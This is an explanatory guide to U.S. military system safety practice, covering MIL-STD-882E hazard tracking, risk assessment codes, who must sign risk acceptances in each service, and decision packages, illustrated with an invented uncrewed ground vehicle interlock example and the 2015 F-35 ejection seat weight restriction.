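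If a bidder prefers its own safety standard to 882E, Thacker advises requiring the bidder to show how that standard meets the minimum in Section 4. The program office should explicitly write the access and data rights into such a contract.

### Failure reports and the risk register

Most programs also keep a failure database, where technicians report broken parts or software that stopped working. These reports are filed after something has failed, but a hazard record can describe a mishap that has never occurred. Many of the reported failures endanger nobody, and the database can also miss hazards. A top-heavy vehicle can roll over with every part working as designed, so a program that tracked only failures might not record the rollover hazard until after a crash.

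The hazard and failure databases should refer to each other, because failure data can show that a hazard is more likely than engineers first judged. However, closing an entry in one should not automatically close the related entry in the other. Replacing a broken strut may resolve the failure report, but the hazard remains if the next strut can break in the same way.

*Environment, Safety, and Occupational Health (ESOH) Risk Management* (Asiello, 2017), a Pentagon briefing, compares the hazard tracking system with the risk register, which records risks to a program's cost, schedule and performance. A register may list an owner, planned measures and an expected closure date, but these fields are optional, and programs use the register less once a system is in operation. Managers treat a program risk as accepted once someone has briefed it at a program review, and a team used to this may forget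 that accepting a hazard's risk requires a signature.

Copying hazards into the register can also obscure who must accept a risk. In Asiello's example of translating hazard codes to the program risk chart, hazards coded 3A, 3B and 3C fall in the same square. The hazard matrix rates the first two Serious and the third Medium, so a manager looking only at the chart could not tell whether the program executive officer had to accept the risk. The register should include the hazard number so readers can look up the original code.

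## Taking a hazard from first entry to closure

A hazard's risk assessment code should change only when evidence supports the change, and each new code may require a different official's signature. In an invented example, a program is developing a 900-kilogram uncrewed ground vehicle that carries supplies under radio control. Technicians do all servicing through its side panels, often with the power on because they need live circuits to find faults. If the vehicle moves while a technician is beside it, it could crush them.

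### The first entry

In the Department of the Army's *System Safety Management Guide* (2008), a hazard statement has one source, one mechanism and one outcome. For this vehicle, the entry might read "drive motors with live power (source) respond to an unintended command (mechanism) and crush a technician beside the vehicle (outcome)".

The vehicle could also roll down a slope when a technician releases the parking brake. The outcome is the same, but cutting power to the motors would not stop a rolling vehicle, so this hazard needs its own entry. If both hazards shared an entry, someone could install a power cutoff, close the entry and leave the second hazard uncontrolled. MIL-STD-882E (882E) is less strict and allows a hazard to have several causal factors. A program that groups causal factors under one hazard should check that its measures cover each factor.

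The engineers assign severity category 1 because a technician could die. For the probability, they look at records from an older remote-controlled vehicle. They estimate a one in 500 chance that unintended movement will kill a technician during one vehicle's life. The program has documented a numerical scale:

- Occasional (C): from one in 1,000 up to one in 100
- Remote (D): from one in a million up to one in 1,000
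- Improbable (E): below one in a million

The initial risk is therefore 1C, or High. Nobody has to accept it yet, because the vehicle exists only as drawings and no one is exposed to the hazard. *Deficiencies in Understanding and Implementing DoD Acquisition Systems Engineering Environment, Safety* (Forbes, 2016) explains that the current risk shown at a program review needs acceptance only if it is also an event risk. Before technicians could work beside a powered prototype at 1C, the component acquisition executive would have to accept the risk.

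The main lines of the hazard's record over its first 32 months would look like this. The target risk is 1E throughout.

| Month | Configuration and event | Code | Evidence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawings only | 1C (High), initial risk | Records from an older vehicle | None needed |
| 9 | Prototype without interlock; two-week driving test | 1D (Serious), event risk | 60 rehearsed stops with no breach of the exclusion zone | Program executive officer; test command concurred |
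| 24 | Version 1 with interlock; fielding of 40 vehicles | 1E (Medium), event risk | Inspection of every vehicle, fault tests and 10,000 switch cycles | Program manager |
| 32 | Version 1; continued use after a near miss | 1D (Serious), event risk | Blocked switches on 3 of 40 vehicles | Program executive officer, for six months; user representative concurred |

### Choosing among the possible measures

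MIL-STD-882E ranks mitigation measures from most to least effective in a list called the system safety design order of precedence. Engineers look for at least one measure of each kind and record the risk assessment code they expect each measure to achieve.

| Order of precedence | Measure for the vehicle | Expected code | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through design | A battery that blocks every service panel until a technician lifts it out | 1F | Rejected: technicians need live circuits to find faults |
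| 2. Change the design to reduce the risk | Service panels farther from the wheels | 1D | Rejected: requires a new hull |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | An interlock that cuts power to the drive motors when a panel opens | 1E | Selected |
| 4. Provide warning devices | A horn that sounds three seconds before the wheels turn | 1C | Selected as an addition |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | An exclusion zone around the powered vehicle | 1D | Selected for tests until the interlock is ready |

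The order makes sense given what each measure depends on. With the battery out, the motors have no power, whatever anyone does. The interlock protects the technician only if its switch works. The horn must work too, and the technician must hear it and get clear in three seconds, which is hard for someone kneeling with an arm inside the vehicle. An exclusion zone depends on people following the rule every time.

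Under 882E, a program may move down the order of precedence when a better kind of measure is not feasible, and it must reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The standard does not define "feasible", so a program can easily reject an expensive redesign just by calling it infeasible. A reviewer should look for the estimated cost, delay or lost capability behind each rejection, such as the price of a new hull if the program says the redesign requires one.

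For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The Army guide adds that devices, training and procedures generally lower the probability of a mishap but not its severity, so only the probability letter changes in this example. The severity category stays at 1 because a 900-kilogram vehicle that gets past the interlock can still kill someone.

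A measure can also create a hazard. If the program had chosen the removable battery, technicians would have had to lift a heavy object at every service, and the record would have needed a new entry for back injuries. Forbes reports that Air Force programs often ran system safety separately from their environmental and occupational health work. Engineers who worked that way could reduce one hazard and make another worse without noticing. Forbes recommends combined teams and a single tracking system for all three fields.

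### Testing before the interlock is ready

In month 9 the program wants to test the vehicle's steering and brakes, but the interlock is more than a year away. The test team sets up a 10-meter exclusion zone around the vehicle that nobody may enter until an observer confirms that the drive motors have no power.

The benefit of this rule depends on how often people break it. The team rehearses 60 maintenance stops with the motors disconnected, and nobody enters the zone early. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule of thumb is that its true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty clean rehearsals therefore support a breach rate below about one in 20. Multiplying this by the original one in 500 gives one in 10,000, which is in the Remote range, so the event risk is 1D.

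This estimate is weak because people behave well in a rehearsal when they know observers are counting, and they may be less careful on the ninth day of a test in the rain. But the risk would return to 1C only if the breach rate exceeded one in two, so the code would still hold if people were much less careful.

The exclusion zone is a procedure, and it is the only measure for this test that changes the risk assessment code. The standard discourages relying only on a procedure for a Catastrophic hazard but does not forbid it. The program should therefore explain in its risk assessment why the test cannot wait and why two weeks is long enough. After the command responsible for the technicians has concurred, an official at program executive officer level decides whether to accept the Serious risk.

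According to Gill, one risk acceptance can cover a series of tests if the system and the test environment keep the same configuration. If the team later moves the test to a narrow lane where nobody can keep 10 meters away, it needs a new assessment and acceptance.

Task 303, an optional contract task in 882E, covers test safety. The contractor helps identify the hazards in each test and any measures used only for that test. Test plans must include procedures for telling operators, maintainers and testers which hazards are known and whether an official has accepted the risk. The technicians in this example should know before they start that the vehicle has no interlock.

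After the test, the contractor analyzes the results for new hazards and changes in known ones. Here, the engineers would check whether the vehicle ever moved without a valid command, even if nobody was near it. Several such movements in two weeks would cast doubt on the one-in-500 estimate.

### Verification and validation

The interlock is ready by month 24. The program must now verify that it is in place and validate that it reduces the risk as intended. The standard requires both steps for every selected measure.

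To verify the interlock, inspectors check all 40 vehicles against the approved drawing, confirming that each panel has a switch wired to the motor power circuit. If they checked only one vehicle, the record would support a lower code only for that vehicle. If five vehicles lacked switches, those five would need their own assessment, and perhaps a more senior official's signature.

Validation starts in an empty test area, where an engineer commands the vehicle to drive while a mechanical arm opens a panel, and measures how far the vehicle travels before it stops. The team then cuts a wire, drops the battery voltage and sends repeated drive commands, because an interlock that stops the vehicle when everything works may leave the motors live when a wire breaks. Task 401, which covers safety verification, requires the contractor to consider such induced or simulated failures.

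A few hundred successful trials would not be enough for 1E. If the interlock worked 300 times in a row, the team could be fairly confident only that it fails less than once in 100 uses. Combined with the one in 500 estimate, this gives one in 50,000, which is still Remote. The combined estimate falls below one in a million only if the interlock fails less than once in 2,000 uses, and showing that takes more than 6,000 trials without a failure. The team opens and closes the switches 10,000 times on a test bench without a failure. The combined estimate is now about one in 1.7 million, and the engineers propose 1E.

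Some measures cannot be tested that many times. Where safety tests are not feasible, Task 401 lets the contractor recommend engineering analyses, comparisons with similar equipment, laboratory tests, mockups or simulations. Without suitable data, the program could have relied on the verbal definitions. A program can write "so unlikely that one can assume it will not occur" much more easily than it can demonstrate it, so a reviewer should ask what supports the claim.

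The warning horn and the maintenance procedure also need checking. Verifying the procedure means confirming that the manual contains the right instructions, while validating it means watching technicians use them, preferably technicians who did not help write them.

The program manager can accept the Medium risk, and the program fields the vehicles. Gill stresses that the official must accept the current risk of the system as fielded, which may differ from the target risk.

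### A near miss reopens the entry

In month 32, a technician opens a panel and kneels beside the vehicle, which lurches forward half a meter. The technician rolls clear unhurt. Investigators find that grit packed around the panel switch had held it down as if the panel were closed, so the motors still had power.

This event is a near miss. It caused no injury or damage, so it doesn't meet 882E's definition of a mishap. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), an adaptation for Air Force space programs, counts near misses and close calls as mishaps for reporting purposes. Other programs can write the same rule into their safety plans. Even without that rule, the near miss counts as evidence, because 882E lists user feedback among the sources that can show a risk is higher than the program thought.

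If the 1E estimate had been right, the chance of a death in the fleet of 40 over its lifetime would have been below one in 25,000. Near misses are more common than deaths, but a near miss in the first eight months is still strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. The standard states a preference for data that is "appropriate and representative", but the bench test ran clean switches for 10,000 cycles in a clean laboratory, which does not represent conditions on a dirt road.

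Inspectors now check every vehicle and find blocked switches on three of the 40. If about one interlock in 13 does not work, the risk of a death is about one in 6,700 for each vehicle, which is Remote, so the code returns to 1D. The engineers should also check the original estimate of a one in 500 chance of a death without the interlock, since the near miss required an unintended command as well as a blocked switch. If that chance were really one in 75 or worse, the code would be 1C.

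The program manager's acceptance no longer covers the vehicles. Gill explains that a new acceptance is required before people continue to be exposed to the higher risk. The program could ground the fleet until it has a fix, but Gill notes that operational forces generally find this unacceptable. Because the hazard arises only during servicing, the program can instead keep the vehicles driving and have technicians stop opening panels on powered vehicles.

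If the users cannot wait for a permanent fix, the official at program executive officer level can accept the 1D risk for a limited time, again with the user representative's concurrence. Gill advises setting a fixed period to fund and install the fix. The program should also introduce signs, procedures, training or protective equipment immediately, mainly so that operators and maintainers know about the new risk. In this example, the official accepts the risk for six months, and technicians must clean and test each switch before servicing a vehicle. The engineers leave the code at 1D because nobody has yet shown that the cleaning works.

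For the permanent fix, the engineers could add a second switch of the same type, but the same grit could block both. Under the Space and Missile Systems Center's optional design criteria, any single failure, human error or common-mode failure (one cause that disables several parts) is unacceptable if it could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. For safety-critical command and control functions, the criteria require a design in which it would take at least three independent failures to cause such a mishap.

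These criteria come from space programs and are not mandatory for ground vehicles, but they would have exposed the weakness in month 24. A technician could die after only two failures, an unintended command and a blocked switch. Adding a sealed magnetic sensor that detects an open panel in a different way would raise the number of failures required to three, provided that grit cannot disable the sensor too.

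The engineers validate the new sensor on muddy vehicles. As technicians install it, inspectors verify each installation, and the program records the modified vehicles as version 2. The program manager can accept the 1E risk for those vehicles once the evidence supports it. The unmodified vehicles stay at 1D under the temporary acceptance. If any still lack the sensor after six months, the program has to ask for another acceptance or stop servicing them with the power on.

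### What "closed" can mean

A program can reasonably mark an entry closed if it has eliminated the hazard (level F), or if all the selected measures are in place and working and the right official has accepted the remaining risk. The ground vehicle's entry closed on the second basis in month 24, although the vehicle could still kill someone, and reopened in month 32.

A reader who sees only "closed" cannot tell these situations apart. Separate labels such as "eliminated" and "risk accepted, monitoring" would help. Programs can choose their own status categories, as the V-22 Osprey program does, but the tracking system should define each one.

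Older Army records need even more care, because the 2008 guide allowed staff to close a hazard in five ways:

- The hazard does not apply to the system.
- The design meets or exceeds suitable standards.
- A design change eliminates or controls the hazard, and tests confirm that it works.
- Devices, training or procedures reduce the risk, tests confirm that they work, and the appropriate official accepts what remains.
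- The program studies possible design changes and their cost, explains why it will not eliminate the hazard, and obtains acceptance of the risk.

Closing an entry because the design meets a standard is the easiest of these methods to misuse. The Army guide warns of abuses and calls this method the last line of defense. It tells staff to check that the standard is current, sufficient and suited to the system's operating environment. For example, the first interlock switch might have met an industrial standard for indoor machinery, but that would not have made it suitable for use on a dirt road.

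The Department of the Army issued a new edition of its *System Safety Management Guide* in 2013, so a record that relies on one of these methods should name the edition. An engineer who inherits an entry closed only because the design met a standard should also look for a signed risk acceptance, because compliance is evidence for a lower risk code but does not replace the signature.

Forbes objects to the word "closed," arguing that hazards and their risks are never closed because the program must reassess them after any system change that could affect them. This is accurate, and the near miss shows why it matters. But a program with hundreds of entries still needs to know which ones have unfinished work, and it can keep a closed status for that purpose as long as everyone understands that an entry may reopen.

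### Why training cannot justify level F

Level F means that the mishap cannot occur because the hazard is no longer present. In this example, the hazard is a vehicle that can move under power while someone is beside it. Training leaves that hazard in place. It may keep people away from the vehicle most of the time, but a tired technician, or a new one who missed the course, faces the same danger as before. Protective equipment such as a helmet and steel-toed boots may reduce some injuries, but it does not remove the hazard either.

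By the same reasoning, the interlock cannot justify level F, however reliable it is, because a switch can fail, and three did in this example.

To justify level F with the removable battery, the engineers would have had to show that no other power source could turn the motors and that technicians never needed to work beside the vehicle with the battery installed. Inspectors would also have had to confirm that every vehicle covered by the entry had the new design.

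The program should keep an eliminated hazard in its record. Suppose another team adds a small auxiliary battery three years later so that technicians can run diagnostics. If that battery can also power the drive motors, the hazard is back. An engineer who searches the record before approving the change would learn why the original design had no such battery.

### Who reviews changes and who closes an entry

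A working group usually reviews the evidence before a hazard's code or status changes. The Army's 2008 guide requires the program manager to charter and fund a System Safety Working Group, which provides the technical expertise to manage the safety effort. For the ground vehicle, the group might include the program office's safety lead, the contractor's safety and drive engineers, the switch supplier, a tester and an experienced maintenance technician.

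If the program office orders Task 105, the contractor's work includes attending the working groups' meetings. Contractor staff summarize the hazard analyses, report problems with mitigation measures, present their assessments of incidents, and work toward agreement on how far each measure has reduced the risk. The task also covers bringing in selected subcontractors and suppliers. The contract must name the groups, set the number or frequency of meetings, and assign roles such as preparing the agenda and minutes.

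The group would read the inspection sheets, fault tests and bench results to assess the proposed change from 1D to 1E in month 24. The maintenance technician might have asked whether anyone had tested a dirty switch. A group of only the engineers who designed the interlock would have been less likely to think of that question.

The group can recommend a code but cannot accept a risk, so an agreement recorded in its minutes does not replace the signature of the program manager or a more senior official.

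The standard does not specify who may close an entry. As with any other change of status, the contractor can propose closure and the program office can approve it. Before approving, the program office's safety lead should have the working group check the evidence, then confirm that a signed acceptance exists for the current configuration. If the hazard was eliminated, the safety lead should instead look for proof that it is gone from every vehicle the entry covers.

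If the group cannot agree on a code, the program should keep the higher-risk one until it has better evidence, and should record the disagreement. Otherwise, members who want to finish on schedule can get their way by outlasting the others. With that record, a program executive officer deciding on a 1D risk that some engineers consider 1E can read both arguments before signing.

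## Finding who must accept the risk and preparing the decision

Under DoDI 5000.88, the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, the component acquisition executive accepts High risks, an official at the program executive officer level accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts the rest. They must do so before exposure to the hazard. The defense acquisition executive, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, can also accept a High risk, but the instruction does not specify when that official replaces the component's executive. Presumably this happens on the large programs whose main decisions the Pentagon makes itself.

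Reviewers should notice a missing signature. The program manager reports risks and acceptance decisions at technical reviews, and every program review and fielding decision must address all High and Serious risks.

### Why higher risks go to more senior officials

DoDI 5000.88 does not explain its tiers of acceptance authority, but one reason for them is that an official who cannot fund a fix can only accept the risk or stop the work. The Department of the Air Force's safety instruction, DAFI 91-202 (2020), requires the deciding official to have the authority to direct and fund a fix, as well as to accept the risk without one.

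Senior officials also see more programs. A program executive officer may know that two other vehicles use the same faulty switch, or that a neighboring program already has a better one. Senior officials are also under less schedule pressure than the program manager. A program manager who has promised a test in March has a strong reason to judge a risk acceptable so that the test can go ahead. But program executive officers and acquisition executives still feel some of that pressure, because they also answer for delivering equipment on time.

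DAFI 91-202 acknowledges that the tiers have a weakness, because a risk level does not reflect how many people or machines face the hazard, or for how long. Suppose a hazard has a one-in-6,700 chance of killing someone during one vehicle's life. The expected number of deaths is 0.006 in a fleet of 40 and 0.6 in a fleet of 4,000, but the code is 1D in both cases, so the same official accepts the risk.

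The Air Force instruction's preferred method is to choose the official who accepts a risk by its projected losses. In its example, a wing commander could accept projected losses of up to $100 million a year, the commander of a major command up to $1 billion, and only the Secretary of the Air Force anything above that. Acquisition programs still choose the official by risk level, because DoDI 5000.88 assigns officials that way.

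A program manager can partly correct for this. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023), a local supplement to the safety instruction, lets a program manager send a risk to a higher official than its risk level requires. A Medium risk can go to the program executive officer, and a Serious one can go to the acquisition executive if the program executive officer agrees. A large fleet would be a good reason to do so.

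### Rules by service

The Army and Navy entries below give the tiers in DoDI 5000.88, which binds both services. Either service can add forms, reviews and time limits, so a program should also check its service's current instruction.

| Setting | High | Serious | Medium and Low | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Army acquisition executive | Program executive officer level | Program manager | No fixed term in DoDI 5000.88 |
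| Navy | Navy acquisition executive | Program executive officer level | Program manager | No fixed term in DoDI 5000.88 |
| Air Force, standard programs | Air Force acquisition executive | Program executive officer | Program manager | Four years for High and Serious |
| Air Force, middle tier (rapid prototyping and fielding) | The program's decision authority | Program manager | Program manager | Four years for High and Serious |
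| Air Force, programs outside the program executive officer structure | Commander of Air Force Materiel Command, or the space equivalent | Center commander | Program manager | Four years for High and Serious |
| Arnold Engineering Development Complex | Commander of the complex | Group or division head | Squadron head | Four years for High and Serious, with reviews every one to three years |

The Air Force has a separate acquisition executive for space systems, who decides on those systems' High risks, according to its acquisition instruction, DAFI 20-101/63-101 (Department of the Air Force, 2025). The instruction's text on mishap risk dates from February 2024.

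The middle-tier row lets a program manager accept a Serious risk, which is hard to reconcile with DoDI 5000.88. That instruction does allow tailoring for each type of program, which may be the basis for the exception. The Life Cycle Management Center's supplement appears stricter, since it calls for the designated decision authority to sign for Serious risks as well as High ones. A middle-tier program at that center should follow the supplement.

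Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs test facilities for the Air Force, departs furthest from the usual tiers. Under the complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), in force since May 1, 2026, its commander approves High risks without consulting anyone outside the complex. The safety offices of the Air Force Test Center and Air Force Materiel Command receive notice within five working days after the acceptance, so they may learn of a High risk when people are already exposed to it.

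This arrangement is reasonable in some respects, because much of the supplement concerns Arnold's own facilities and equipment, and the commander knows them and the people who work there. But the commander also has tests to complete, and so is less independent of the schedule than a more senior official would be. A program that brings a prototype to Arnold should still obtain the acceptance DoDI 5000.88 requires, because a local supplement cannot waive a department-wide rule.

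Arnold also uses different names for the levels. Its "Medium" corresponds to Serious in MIL-STD-882E (882E), and its "Low" covers 882E's Medium and Low. Anyone copying an Arnold entry into a program's hazard tracking system must translate the level, or a Serious risk could wrongly go to the program manager for acceptance.

### Joint programs, delegation and shared parts

In a joint program, the lead component provides the acceptance authorities. If the Navy leads a program that also supplies the Air Force, the Navy's acquisition executive accepts a High risk for both services' crews. The Air Force gives its input through its own user representative.

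DoDI 5000.88 has no general rule on delegation. Its phrase "program executive officer-level" leaves room for an official of equivalent standing to accept a Serious risk, but it has no such wording for High risks. The Air Force safety instruction forbids delegation both in standard programs and in those outside the program executive officer structure, so a deputy cannot sign for the executive in Air Force programs, even when the executive is traveling.

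The Department of the Air Force's airworthiness instruction, DAFI 62-601, provides a special arrangement for flight testing. The acquisition executive of certain major programs accepts the High risks inherent in the design once, before the first flight, then delegates the test campaign to the Air Force Test Center. Engineers continue to assess airworthiness during the campaign, and the program office must notify the executive immediately of any new High risk. The executive therefore doesn't have to sign before every flight, but the arrangement works only if engineers recognize new risks promptly.

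A part can also have a different risk level from the system that contains it. The Life Cycle Management Center gives the example of a hazard that is Serious for an engine but only Medium for an aircraft with several engines. Its system safety office settles disagreements between the offices involved. It is also the office to ask when it is unclear who must sign, because it can get an answer from the policy staff above it.

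These rules do not cover operational risk, which the Air Force treats as risk from using a system beyond the limits of its design, specification or requirements. For example, a commander who orders a vehicle up a slope steeper than its specification allows has to manage that risk.

### How the matrix can change the signature

Changing a program's risk matrix can change which official must accept a risk without reducing the risk itself. Air Force programs must therefore use the standard matrix unless the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase, approves another. The chief engineer records the matrix and any approval in the systems engineering plan.

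The Life Cycle Management Center offers numerical thresholds that a program can add to the probability levels, given per flight hour, sortie or use. Occasional runs from one in 100,000 up to one in 10,000, Remote runs from one in a million up to one in 100,000, and Improbable covers anything rarer.

If an aircraft hazard causes one fatal crash in every two million flight hours, it is Improbable on a per-flight-hour scale, so its code is 1E and the program manager can accept it. But if each aircraft flies 5,000 hours in its life, the chance of a fatal crash is one in 400 per aircraft. That is Occasional on the per-vehicle scale in the earlier ground vehicle example, so the code becomes 1C and the acquisition executive has to decide.

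Both calculations are correct and describe the same hazard, but they use different units of exposure. 882E defines its probability levels over the life of one item, so a program that uses hourly rates should show what those rates mean for a whole aircraft and for the fleet. The Arnold supplement calls a probability "without meaning" unless it is tied to a specific exposure period.

If a contractor's codes follow civil aviation conventions or an older edition of MIL-STD-882, the Life Cycle Management Center requires the program to convert them to 882E codes before anyone accepts the risk.

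### How long an acceptance lasts

Gill explains that an acceptance covers only a particular configuration, way of operating and environment, so an acceptance for fielding may not cover use in the Arctic. Before each test with known hazards, an Air Force chief engineer issues a safety release that lists those hazards and their formal acceptances. A test director can compare that list with the vehicle on the range.

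882E also requires a new acceptance when the estimated risk changes, even if the risk has fallen. The requirement, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, applies when data show that a risk is "higher or lower than previously recognized".

When a program lowers the level of a High or Serious risk, the Air Force also requires the official who accepted the original risk to approve the new assessment, after the same offices have reviewed it. In the ground vehicle example, a better sensor reduced the risk from 1D to 1E. A program manager can normally accept a 1E risk, but in an Air Force program the program executive officer would have to approve that change.

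Air Force acceptances of High and Serious risks expire after four years. The program must then update the assessment with the latest information, send it through the same offices and request acceptance as if for the first time. If the acceptance authority leaves, the successor must receive notice of the earlier decision within 60 working days. The change of authority does not restart the four years or require the successor to accept the risk again, so a program can operate for a time under an acceptance signed by someone who has left.

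The assessment behind a risk acceptance can become invalid before the acceptance expires. The Air Force instruction advises treating an assessment as invalid if mishaps show that its assumptions were significantly wrong, or if new technology makes a better fix practical.

### When a High risk appears in a fielded system

DoDI 5000.88 requires risk acceptance before exposure to a hazard, but users of a fielded system may already be exposed when engineers discover the hazard. An earlier instruction contained the same rule, and *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015) describes the resulting choice between obtaining acceptance instantly and stopping use of the whole system as "impossible".

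In September 2015, the Air Force gave program managers who found an unaccepted High risk 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the head of the lead command, which represents the system's users. The notice created an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless either official objected. The program manager then had to request a longer acceptance while engineers looked for a fix and estimated its cost.

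Under this procedure silence counted as acceptance. A busy executive could become responsible for a High risk without reading the notice.

The current Air Force acquisition instruction instead requires the program executive officer to notify the lead command and the acquisition staff "as soon as possible". The program executive officer and the lead command then decide whether to take the system out of service. If taking it out of service is not viable, they work with the acquisition staff to agree on interim risk acceptance by the lead command, the acquisition executive or both. Meanwhile, the program office prepares the full request.

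The newer text is an improvement because it calls for an actual decision, but it gives no deadline in hours and no maximum length for the interim period. It also allows the lead command to accept the risk alone, which would leave the program without the signature that DoDI 5000.88 requires for a High risk. A careful program would ask the acquisition executive for a dated interim decision, even if it is only a paragraph long.

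### The decision package

The official bases the decision on a system safety risk assessment, which describes one hazard's risk and the options for dealing with it. The Air Force requires seven elements: the hazard, the level of risk, the exposure period, the projected losses, the mitigation options, the views of users and others affected, and the official's authority and decision. For a High risk, the assessment must also describe what would happen to the mission if the system left service and explain why the program rejected other options.

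The table below shows how a program might fill in a package for the ground vehicle after its near miss, when grit had blocked the panel switches on three of 40 vehicles. The example uses a ten-year vehicle life and spreads the risk evenly over that time. The costs are invented.

| Part of the package | Entry for the ground vehicle |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Live drive motors respond to an unintended command while a technician works beside the vehicle; grit can stop the interlock from cutting the power |
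| Worst credible outcome | Death of a technician (category 1) |
| Risk level | 1D, Serious; about one death in 6,700 vehicle lifetimes |
| Configuration | Version 1, all 40 vehicles |
| Exposure | Servicing with the power on, for six months |
| Projected losses | About a one in 3,300 chance of a death in six months; about one in 170 over the life of the fleet without a fix |
| Option A: stop servicing with the power on | No equipment cost; effective today; technicians cannot trace some electrical faults, so several vehicles stay out of use |
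| Option B: add a sealed magnetic sensor | $120,000; all vehicles finished in six months; expected code 1E |
| Option C: keep the present switch | No cost; risk stays at 1D |
| Interim controls | Clean and test every switch before servicing; tell every technician about the near miss |
| Views of users | Concurrence of the user representative, with any conditions |
| Recommendation | Choose option B and accept the risk for six months, with the interim controls in force |
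| Authority and decision | Program executive officer under DoDI 5000.88; decision, signature, date and expiry date |

Unlike the code, the projected losses show the official how the risk grows with time. A one in 3,300 chance over six months may be tolerable while technicians install a sensor, but a one in 170 chance over ten years, to save $120,000, is much harder to defend. Air Force programs must show the projected losses both for the acceptance period and for the system's life without a fix. They may also convert deaths and injuries into money to compare them with the price of a fix.

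The "worst credible" outcome is the most severe one that could plausibly happen, but a less severe outcome can determine who signs. Suppose a hazard could kill someone (1E) or sever a technician's hand (2C). The death is a Medium risk and the lost hand is a Serious one, so the program executive officer must decide whether to accept the risk. The Air Force instruction requires assessing the probability of each outcome, and the package must include lesser outcomes whose projected losses are within a factor of ten of the largest.

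### What makes a package fit to sign

A package should contain everything the official needs to decide. The Air Force instruction warns against relying on information presented separately. If the program manager explains in a meeting that the sensor may arrive three months late, that belongs in the package, because the next official to inherit the risk will not have attended the meeting.

Someone other than the program's own staff should check the risk level. In an airworthiness bulletin, the U.S. Air Force requires a technical authority to approve the hazard, severity and probability before the acceptance authority decides. Where policy calls for a safety office review, the office checks the calculations, looks for mishap data the program missed and tests the assumptions behind the projected losses. The accepting official receives the results with the package.

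The Arnold supplement has a useful check on optimistic estimates. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so a program whose main mitigation depends on people cannot claim a probability below Occasional. In the ground vehicle example, engineers used an exclusion zone to lower the risk of an early driving test from 1C to 1D. Under Arnold's rule, the risk would probably have stayed at 1C, and the test would have needed approval for a High risk instead of a Serious one.

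An official has good reason to return a package with any of these defects:

- It gives a probability without a period or number of uses.
- It counts a planned measure as if it were already in place.
- It rejects an option as too expensive or too slow without a cost or date.
- It leaves out the option of not doing the activity at all.
- It asks for acceptance "until fixed", with no date on which the acceptance ends.
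- Only a specialist can follow it.

A program needs to allow time for reviews in its schedule. An Air Force High-risk package for a standard program goes to the safety and engineering offices, the relevant commanders, the program executive officer and the Air Force's chief of safety before it reaches the acquisition executive. The Life Cycle Management Center requires its own safety office to see the package first, and the official accepting the risk to sign a formal memorandum. The Center also keeps a database of accepted High and Serious risks, where reviewers in higher safety offices can look for the acceptance without asking the program.

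### What the official can do besides sign

An official can refuse the risk even if the user representative has concurred, but less drastic choices are often better. The official can choose and fund a different option from the one recommended, or allow the activity only in daylight, at low speed or with fewer people nearby. For the ground vehicle, a program executive officer might accept the risk for two months instead of six and ask for a progress report before extending it. If the numbers look weak, the official can also require another test before deciding.

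The official should record restrictions in the decision itself. If a spoken restriction never reaches the technicians, they will work as though the official had accepted the risk without it.

Refusing to accept a risk does not always stop people from using a fielded system. Forbes explains that under the Air Force's 2015 procedure, the program manager and the acquisition executive could recommend grounding an aircraft fleet but could not order it. If the executive refused to accept a High risk, the commander of each command using the aircraft had to either ground that command's aircraft or accept the risk and keep flying them.

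### The F-35 ejection seat

In 2015 the Air Force had to decide whether lighter pilots could keep flying the F-35A fighter. The ejection seat was supposed to be safe for anyone weighing 103 to 245 pounds. According to the Air Force's *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots*, a test had shown an unacceptable risk of neck injury to lighter pilots when the parachute opened after a low-speed ejection.

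The Air Force divided the pilots by weight. It barred those under 136 pounds from flying the aircraft until the manufacturer solved the problem. This restriction affected one pilot. Pilots from 136 to 165 pounds faced a higher risk than in older fighters' seats, but the Air Force accepted that risk on the recommendation of its airworthiness authorities and let them continue flying. It estimated that one ejection at such low speeds would occur per 100,000 flight hours.

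The restriction had begun on August 27, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *F-35 Ejection Seat Issue Grounds Lighter Pilots*. All three versions of the F-35 used the same seat. Members at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the program heard that the lighter pilots faced "a high risk of serious injury".

The decision shows why a risk acceptance package should cover exposure to the hazard. By barring one pilot, the Air Force removed those at greatest risk and kept almost everyone else flying. But the group at greatest risk would have grown as more pilots moved to the F-35. Roll Call's *F-35 Ejection Seats Could Endanger Many Pilots* (2015) estimated from historical weights of Air Force officers that about 7 percent of pilots could be at "high risk" and another 27 percent at "serious risk" in ejections near takeoff or landing. A risk acceptance based only on the F-35 pilots in 2015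 would not have been sound for a much larger force.

The one in 100,000 figure also needs careful reading because it is the probability of a low-speed ejection, not of a death. It is exactly the lower limit of Occasional on the thresholds the Life Cycle Management Center published in 2023. The risk would be High (code 1C) if every such ejection killed the pilot, but Serious (1D) if half did. Which official must accept the risk would therefore depend on how often the neck injury was fatal, a figure the Air Force statement does not include.

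The risk to pilots above the accepted weight range was also uncertain. Roll Call reported that some senior Air Force officials worried about pilots weighing up to 199 pounds who wore the newest helmet, which was heavier than the old one. They attributed the uncertainty to a lack of tests with mannequins heavier than 136 pounds. If they were right, the Air Force had limited evidence for its 165-pound boundary, and a package should have made that plain to whoever signed. The helmet was also part of the configuration, so an acceptance based on the older helmet would not have covered the new one.

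The Air Force defended its decision partly by noting that it had accepted similar risks in earlier ejection seats. That precedent shows consistency, but not that a safer seat was impractical. In its statement, the Air Force attributed the decision to "Air Force leaders" without naming the official who accepted the risk or giving a date for reconsidering it. A public announcement need not contain the whole decision package, but the signed record should include the official's name and the reconsideration date.

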